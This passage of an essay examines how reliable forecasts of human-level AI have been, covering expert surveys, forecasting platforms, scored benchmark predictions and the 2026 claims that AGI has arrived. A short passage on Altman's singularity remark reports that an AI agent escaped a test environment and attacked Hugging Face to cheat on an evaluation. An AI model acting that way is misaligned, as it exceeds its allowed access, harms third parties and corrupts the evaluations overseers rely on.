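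Optimism can also affect who becomes an expert. People who expect quick progress in AI are more likely to choose it as a career, and those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on AGI. This could explain the 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of the rest of the field. But AGI researchers may also know something that others do not, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* says the data cannot rule this out. It treats the gap as a likely upper limit on the bias. The effect on the collection could still be large, since AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 forecasts since 2000, when few people in the field worked on general intelligence.

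### The Maes-Garreau law

Another explanation for early dates is that people hope to live to see the event. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed that most favourable predictions about a future technology fall near the last date the forecaster could still be alive. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Maes's search for people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Kelly quotes, each person's predicted date matched the year they would turn seventy. Nobody kept the data, so this is impossible to check.

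If everyone followed the law exactly and expected to live to 80, a forecaster aged 30 would put AI fifty years ahead and one aged 70 would put it ten years ahead. The correlation between age and the number of years to the predicted date would then be −1. In the cleaned collection it was −0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala tested the law differently, using 55 forecasts for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 percent, came within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

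These results are strong evidence against the law as applied to human-level AI, but they do not exclude a looser version, in which people favour dates within their own lifetimes. If forecasters aged 30, 40 and 50 all said "twenty years", most of them could expect to live to see the event, even though age made no difference to how many years away they placed it. Kelly's own small search for singularity predictions supports only this looser version.

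The law may also fit forecasts of other technologies better. Human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, but copying a mind into a computer might, and many people hope the singularity would too. Wishful thinking has therefore more plausibly influenced forecasts like Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity than his date of 2029 for human-level AI.

### Whether past failure discredits present forecasts

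Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012, most of them made before enthusiasm and funding fell in the 1980s and 1990s. The failed forecasts had looked ahead over much the same range of years as the whole collection, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes. But most of the 95 forecasts had not yet been tested. The median predicted date for all 95 was 2030, so at least half are still open in 2026.

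The comparison also has a flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates with a scenario like this one. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. If there is still no AI by the end of 2010, all three ten-year forecasts have failed, along with two of the twenty-year forecasts and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of all the forecasts.

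Forecasts with short horizons fail first, so failed forecasts should have shorter horizons than the whole set even if forecasters' habits never change. If the two sets match, later forecasters must have been choosing shorter horizons than earlier ones. The match therefore suggests that habits did change, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded. Better evidence for their view comes from AI Impacts, which directly compared forecasts from before and after 2000. It found that their horizons were similar and that the largest difference, about 15 percentage points, could easily be due to chance.

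#### What "twenty years away" is worth

The argument from past failure is stronger in terms of probability. A forecast is evidence only if people are more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Let N mean that AI will arrive within 25 years, and let S mean that an expert says it is "twenty years away". By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

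P(N | S) = P(S | N) · P(N) / [P(S | N) · P(N) + P(S | not N) · P(not N)]

Suppose a listener starts by giving N a probability of 30 percent. If 35 percent of experts would say "twenty years" whether or not it was true, the result is

0.35 × 0.30 / (0.35 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.70) = 0.30

If experts are equally likely to say AI is near whether or not it is, a listener learns nothing from hearing one say so, however distinguished the expert. If instead 50 percent of experts would say so when AI was near and only 25 percent when it was not, hearing it would raise the probability that AI is near from 30 percent to 46 percent.

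Past failures help to estimate how often experts say "twenty years" when AI is further away than that. How often they would say it if AI were near is unknown, because no human-level machine has yet arrived to show which forecasts were right. The record therefore cannot prove that the phrase is uninformative, but it does limit how much the phrase should change a listener's estimate. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance of AI within twenty years, and 35 percent of experts say "twenty years" when it is false. Even if every expert would say it when it was true, one such statement could raise the listener's estimate only to 55 percent.

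Horizons have also stayed similar over time, which is suspicious because forecasters who follow events might be expected to change their minds. AI Impacts considers this weaker evidence than it seems, because a reasonable person can sometimes give the same answer for decades. For example, someone who thinks AI has a constant chance of about 3.4 percent of arriving each year would give it even odds of arriving within twenty years, and could consistently say "twenty years" in both 1980 and 2000. But few people could be sure of such a figure, and anyone unsure of it should lower it as years pass without success. The defence is therefore weaker for a forecaster who gives the same answer for fifty years than for one who does so for ten.

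Forecasts on other subjects offer little help. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (Open Philanthropy, 2019), Muehlhauser examined past forecasts of ten years or more and found most of them hard to learn from. Many were too vague to judge, few gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with.

#### How representative the failures were

Muehlhauser's 2016 review found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards spoke of it as likely within a few decades. The search for forecasts found only three made between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser thinks a second boom in the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task. The familiar story that the field repeatedly promised human-level AI and failed to deliver it therefore rests largely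 on a single period.

Even in that period, the optimists' views may not have been typical of their colleagues'. Most early papers on AI did not mention how soon human-level machines would come, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write about it. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to expect more from computers. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future". Neither Pierce nor Shannon gave a date, so neither could appear in a collection of dated forecasts.

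The one early survey also suggests that the famous optimists were unusual. In 1972 the median computer scientist expected human-level machine intelligence in about fifty years, though the survey seems to have offered no choices between twenty and fifty. The failed early forecasts are therefore good evidence that a few confident founders were wrong, but much weaker evidence about experts in general.

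Muehlhauser thought he might well have believed the optimists of the 1960s after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits he can't be sure, since he already knew how the forecasts had turned out. If he is right, careful forecasters could have avoided the errors of the 1960s and can avoid repeating them today.

#### Forecasts from measured trends

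Defenders of current forecasts also point out that many of them start from measured trends, whereas some early ones were little more than a feeling. Armstrong and colleagues support this distinction in general, having found that explicit models tend to do better than unaided expert judgement. But a forecast can still fail if it extends the wrong trend. All three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 extended the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Armstrong and Sotala object that such a forecast works only if the forecaster can show that AI will need no new insights once the hardware exists, a step many leave out. Moravec's record is an example, because the hardware arrived early without the robots he had forecast.

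Some forecasters now extend trends in what AI systems can do. One measure is the 80 percent time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts of this measure with results. With more than seven months of 2026 remaining, one model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, already within the range that the median expert and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) had predicted for the year. Their forecasts therefore seemed more likely to be too low than too high.

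Unlike Simon and Minsky with their forecasts of human-level AI, these forecasters get feedback within months, so they can find out whether they tend to expect too much or too little and correct themselves. But a forecast of human-level AI still requires two judgements on which nobody has had any feedback: how long a time horizon would be enough, and whether success at tasks that researchers can time and score carries over to the rest of human mental work.

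## Expert surveys and forecasting platforms, checked against events

Expert surveys and forecasting platforms, where people can revise their predictions as news comes in, have produced many dates for human-level machine intelligence, but only the date from the oldest survey has passed. Forecasts of nearer events, such as test scores, can be checked sooner and can show whether the same kinds of people tend to expect too much or too little progress.

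### The early surveys

In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human level. Their median answer was fifty years, or 2022. ChatGPT was released late that year, but no machine could yet do the whole range of human mental work. The median is approximate because the survey offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, but it was a much better forecast than Simon's date of 1985.

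In *How long until human-level AI?*, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel (2011) report the views of 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers working on general intelligence. According to Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* (2010), they adapted their questions mainly from a survey of climate scientists about the effect of airborne particles. Most respondents expected human-level AI within a few decades, but respondents disagreed strongly about which milestones would come first. AI Impacts gives the median forecast for human-level AI as 2040.

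The respondents, mostly Goertzel's colleagues in a small field, also doubted that massive funding would make much difference, especially if it went to only a few approaches. Goertzel, by contrast, thought money was the main thing missing, and he was telling audiences that same year that a singularity could come by 2016 if people really tried.

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed a wider group. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. The respondents were attendees of two conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and 29 of the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, provided that science continued without major disruption. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040, and the median among the 29 highly cited authors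 was 2050. Matching a typical person in most professions is a fairly low standard, so these dates should come earlier than dates for a machine that can do everything.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, show how much forecasts depend on the standard used. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the share of paid human tasks that machines could do. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do 90 percent of these tasks within 25 years, and the same chance that they could do 99 percent within 50 years. People at the conference on human-level AI were more certain of their forecasts and gave earlier dates than those at the other two.

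The respondents also estimated that machines could already do 21.5 percent of the tasks people are paid to do, and that the figure would rise to 40 percent in five years. Those five years ended in 2023, but nobody can check the forecast because there is no agreed way to count those tasks.

### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys, asking researchers who publish at leading AI conferences much the same questions since 2016. The table gives the year by which the combined answers imply a 50% chance.

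| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2130s | Over 70 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for every task hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for which a separate team surveyed 296 researchers in 2019, also reported 2060 and found no significant change since 2016. The date then moved 12 or 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

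Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop reflect the passage of time, and the other 19 came from researchers moving their forecast earlier than 2061. Good forecasters should sometimes revise their dates later as well as earlier, since anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. Three revisions in the same direction are too few to prove a bias, but the jump after ChatGPT suggests that many researchers had not thought hard about the question in 2022, or had badly misjudged what language models would soon do.

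The 2042 estimate comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. Because of that delay, it does not reflect any of the systems released in 2025 or 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, then removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where it found respondents.

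A low response rate distorts a survey's results most if people with unusual views are more likely to answer. AI Impacts checked for this in its 2023 survey, and Korzekwa et al. report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about characteristics AI Impacts could observe, such as career stage, but researchers' feelings about the subject could still have affected whether they answered.

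### All tasks and all occupations

The two columns of dates come from two nearly identical questions. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. It told both groups to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

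An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. If T is the date for tasks and O the date for occupations, O cannot be later than T. For any year t, the probabilities should therefore satisfy

P(O ≤ t) ≥ P(T ≤ t)

In every survey, the answers break this rule by more than half a century. In 2023, for example, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but only a 10 percent chance that they could do every occupation by 2037.

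AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but the order of the questions may be partly responsible. Respondents in the occupation group first gave dates for particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. This probably made them think of hard cases. "Every task" is more abstract, and a researcher may picture the tasks AI is tested on rather than work such as calming a frightened patient or repairing an old roof.

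The answers therefore do not show a settled opinion that 2042 obviously summarizes. *2022 AI expert survey results*, a preliminary report on that year's survey, states that the headline date was biased because it left out the answers about occupations. News coverage has usually reported the earlier date without that warning.

AI Impacts also asked for forecasts in two forms. Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance of success reached 10, 50 and 90 percent, while others gave the chance of success within a fixed number of years. The second form tends to produce later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, counts such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

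The same survey answers can produce different dates depending on how they are analysed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that each respondent supplies only a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst has to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose a researcher gives a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 30 percent chance within 50, but doesn't say when the chance would reach 50 percent. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, it reaches 50 percent after 80 years. If the analyst instead assumes a constant yearly chance that fits the 30 percent figure, it takes 97 years. This problem affects distant dates such as 2098 most, because they often lie beyond anything respondents were asked about.

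*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for example, lists 100 years as the 2016 survey's median answer for the full automation of labour, while the curve combining all the forecasts crossed 50 percent after about 120 years.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about AGI, with a definition much more exact than those in the older surveys. The system must be commercially available and meet two conditions:

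- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

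Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel sound more confident than it was. For the overall chance to reach 50 percent, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional date is about 2057. This is a rough calculation, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

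The panel's forecast is oddly late compared with that of AI Impacts. Even with the condition attached, its date is eight years later than 2042, although its definition is in most respects easier to meet than "every task better and more cheaply", since it excludes physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person. The panel also answered sixteen months later, after fast progress. Wording is unlikely to explain the gap. The choice of respondents is a likelier cause, since economists and policy researchers may expect more obstacles than machine-learning researchers do. Requiring every occupation may also have made the panel think of hard cases, as it seems to have done in the AI Impacts surveys.

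The panel's questions often ask what the panelists will say in the future. Such questions can be resolved even when no objective test exists, but the results are easy to misreport. In an earlier wave, experts estimated on average that 23 percent of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The institute at first presented this as a 23 percent probability of the scenario. But if everyone were certain that exactly 23 percent of panelists would choose the scenario, the probability of a majority choosing it would be zero. The institute corrected its report after readers, including the blogger titotal, pointed out the error, according to a discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

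### Metaculus and the newest poll

For several years, forecasters on Metaculus have been revising their dates for two kinds of general AI. The easier question is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. For the harder question, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, do well on tests of general knowledge and programming, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

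At the end of 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave even odds of the harder event happening by about 2031. In late July 2026, the site's list of questions showed October 2032 for the harder event and August 2028 for the easier one. After nineteen months, the harder event was still forecast to be about six years away. Its date had moved later, in the opposite direction from the AI Impacts surveys, but was still ten years earlier than theirs.

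The rules of these questions may influence the dates as much as general progress does. Slow progress in robotics could delay the harder event even if a machine did all office work. The easier one requires a system with fewer than ten of the college entrance exams in its training data, and models trained on much of the internet have many more in theirs. A company might have to build a special system to satisfy this rule, and it would have little reason to.

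A poll from October 2026 gives much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, meaning a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it had not been trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3 percent said that AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five. The median answer is therefore around 2029. But 52.4 percent said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and "a wide range" of tasks is a much lower standard than "every task" or "every occupation".

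Averaging these dates would be a mistake because they refer to different events. A group can also disagree widely even when its median forecast is precise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter at 30 percent or less.

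### Short-range forecasts that have come due

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict how AI would do on several tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best program then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022 and 52 percent by the middle of 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. But just before the 2022 deadline, Google announced a language model that scored 50.3 percent, close to what the forecasters had expected three years later.

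The forecasters did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. On one question they overestimated progress instead of underestimating it, expecting image-recognition programs to become harder to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to a picture than those programs did.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The organisers rewarded its 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had reached their deadlines, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. However, both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists.

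Forecasters were most clearly wrong about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median specialist expected AI to win a gold medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. On average, specialists had put the probability of this happening by 2025 at 8.6 percent, and superforecasters at 2.3 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants also underestimated AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Across all four questions, specialists gave the actual results an average probability of about 25 percent, and superforecasters about 10 percent.

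A superforecaster's record comes mostly from questions about politics and economics, where assuming slow change usually works well. That habit hurt their forecasts here. But the four failures were not independent, because all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, and a forecaster who misjudged that would get all of them wrong.

The AI Impacts respondents made a similar error about mathematics in 2023. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that they expected AI to take 22 years, until about 2045, to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. GPT-6 Astra's contribution to the problem of prime gaps in 2026 suggests that this was far too late, although the model may not have met the survey's standard by itself.

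#### The forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the 421 responses. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They therefore expected much faster progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

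The table puts their forecasts beside the others. A score forecast that is too low means that the forecaster expected progress too late.

| Made | Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | MATH, mid-2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| 2021 | MMLU, mid-2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| 2021 | Resistance to altered images, mid-2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |
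| 2022 | Olympiad gold, specialists | 2030 | 2025 | 5 years too late |
| 2022 | Olympiad gold, superforecasters | 2035 | 2025 | 10 years too late |
| Early 2025 | RE-Bench (machine-learning research), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost exact |
| Early 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost exact |
| Early 2025 | OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
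| Early 2025 | Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Early 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| Early 2025 | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Almost half too low |
| Early 2025 | Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Over three times too high |

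These forecasters did much better on test scores than the groups of 2021 and 2022, but they had the advantage of several years of steady gains, which gave them trends to extend. Some who forecast too low on Cybench, a test of hacking, had ignored the trend and relied on a sense that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because these would attract scrutiny.

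The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from public software projects, may have been too high partly because of faults in the benchmark. Epoch AI thought that between 5 and 10 percent of the benchmark's problems were faulty. But in February 2026 OpenAI reported on 138 problems that its models often failed, which made up 27.6 percent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 percent of those, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct answers. A forecaster could therefore have been right about the models' ability and still have predicted too high a score.

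The same people also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60 percent for computer security, 65 percent for the ability to act independently, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average squared error is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are too few to judge the group, but most of the error came from doubt that language models could give useful help to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed the category.

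The experts on the 2026 panel may be underestimating progress, as specialists have before, though on a smaller scale. They expected the 80 percent time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a new model had almost reached 3.4 hours before the survey closed.

#### AI 2027

Forecasters who expect very fast progress have also been wrong, usually by predicting advances too early. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes how AI might automate AI research by 2027 and become superintelligent soon afterwards, with enough numbers for readers to check it along the way. It predicted a top score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the record was still 80.9 percent at the end of the year. Its forecast of 65 percent on OSWorld for the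 middle of the year held up better, since the record had passed that by December.

Early in 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. People can be generous when they grade themselves, as Kurzweil was, but these authors reported a shortfall in the measurable quantities, which are the easiest part for others to check.

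The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, this would take 35 months, until about March 2028. A one-year delay is small compared with the disagreement between the surveys. However, later events in the scenario depend on AI speeding up its own development, so a slow start could delay them longer. Not every author's median was 2027. Epoch AI notes that one author, Eli Lifland, had a median of around 2031 for AGI at about the time of publication.

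### From test scores to human-level intelligence

A forecaster's record on AI benchmark scores is not enough to judge their forecast of when AI will reach human level, because that date also depends on how far a machine with a given score still is from doing everything that people do. People who underestimated the scores have therefore not necessarily predicted human-level AI too late. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* considers a simple version of the opposite inference, that the 2025 forecasters' success on benchmarks supports their median forecast of 2030 for human-level intelligence, but calls it naive.

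The 2026 panel's forecasts show how important that distance is. Its median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030, and AGI twenty years later, by 2050, if it comes this century. Superforecasters gave 2028 and 2047, a gap of nineteen years. If models complete the software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected, that result would be consistent with two different corrections to their AGI date. Keeping the twenty-year gap would move AGI only to 2048, while assuming that everything happens twice as fast as they expected, counting from 2026, would move it to 2038.

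It is even consistent with no correction. A forecaster in 2022 might have predicted Olympiad gold for 2035 because she thought it would require broad reasoning and planning. When a machine won gold in 2025 and still could not run a small office, she learned that the contest required less than she had thought. She should now expect machines to pass other tests sooner, but also expect each pass to be a smaller step toward human-level intelligence. Simon and Newell would have had to revise their views about chess in the same way.

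Epoch AI found that, in the 2025 forecasts, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected them later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, an economist of AI who expects human-level machines to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about what benchmark scores mean, so another year of good scores does little to settle it.

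There are good reasons to expect models to do better on tests than at work. Companies train their models to do well on famous benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified is often the first result in an announcement. Test tasks are also tidier than jobs. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning problems, each with starting code and a score that the program can use to check its progress. A researcher at an AI company works with millions of lines of code and several unfinished projects, and may not know for months whether an idea was good.

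But the revenue forecast is evidence against treating the gap only as a reason for caution. Customers pay for useful work rather than test scores, and the three companies' combined revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, much more than even this unusually optimistic group had expected. Part of the error came from a starting figure that was several months old. Even with an up-to-date figure, tripling in a year, the top of the range that many forecasters assumed, would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. Revenue is a poor measure of generality, because it can rise when more people use a tool for the same narrow jobs. Still, the error shows that forecasters can underestimate AI's practical value even when they predict its test scores correctly.

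## Whether human-level machine intelligence has already arrived

During 2026, several people in the AI industry said that human-level machine intelligence already existed, and some said the singularity had begun. If they are right, Goertzel's forecasts of 2027 to 2030 were slightly too late, and the median answers to the large expert surveys were at least fifteen years too late. But the speakers meant different things, so scoring the forecasts requires knowing what each of them meant.

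### What the speakers meant

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said twice that AGI has arrived. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a test, whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and asked if this might happen within five to twenty years. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). In the same interview he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

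Kahn notes that few researchers accept Fridman's test, since a successful business may not need the full range of human mental skills. Huang's qualification makes the test even easier to pass, because a craze can briefly push a weak company's value past a billion dollars.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more guarded when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he told reporters people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but Axios reported that he left users to decide. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that, when pressed by reporters, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A spiritual concept cannot be tested, and OpenAI's launch page did not call Astra AGI.

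OpenAI's charter gives a testable definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* discusses it alongside Astra's results on three tests of practical work. Astra scored 72.6 percent at operating a computer, 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of workflows with many steps, where it more than doubled the score of OpenAI's previous model. It is hard to say that a system outperforms people at most valuable work when it fails more than half of such workflows, but the scores alone don't settle the matter because they don't show how often people would succeed at the same tasks.

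Three days later, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without Brockman's caution. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, and that his post promised another 400,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

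Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. TechSpot (2026) wrote that Huang sounded both times as if he were trying to sell chips. A commercial interest does not make his claim false, but his two statements contradict each other unless he changed his definition in between, because AGI that already existed in March could not have arrived with Astra in September.

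In July, Sam Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, connects the remark with Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he expected gradual change as each new ability became routine. In that sense, a singularity can begin while daily life looks normal, so it is hard to think of an observation that would show it had not begun.

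Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, replied that a singularity would require an AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) judge Altman's claim by Vinge's idea of a machine that exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, and argue that current models do neither. A language model's internal settings stay fixed while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. They also reject the idea that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

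Their first argument is weaker than it looks. In Good's version of the feedback, each machine helps design the next, so no machine has to change itself while running. Whether AI is now speeding up AI research in that way is a separate question. The argument about the ladder is better, and it counts against the phrase "human-level" as much as against "singularity". A forecaster can avoid the problem by listing particular tasks and saying how well a person does each.

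### One forecast under three definitions

The meaning of AGI has changed since people began using the term. Kahn traces the term to Mark Gubrud, a graduate student who wrote in 1997 about systems that could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. A few years later Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested the term to Goertzel for a book they were working on. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first included physical work such as fixing a car, but most researchers narrowed their definitions as robotics fell behind. A narrower definition makes an old forecast easier to fulfil even if the machines don't improve.

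*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them, which most definitions combine. Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?* that both are matters of degree. Neither scale marks where AGI begins, so anyone who dates its arrival has to choose that point.

Suppose a forecaster said in 2022 that there was a 70 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. The squared error is 0.3², or 0.09, if AGI arrives in time, and 0.7², or 0.49, if it does not. The same forecast can be scored under three definitions of AGI that people have used.

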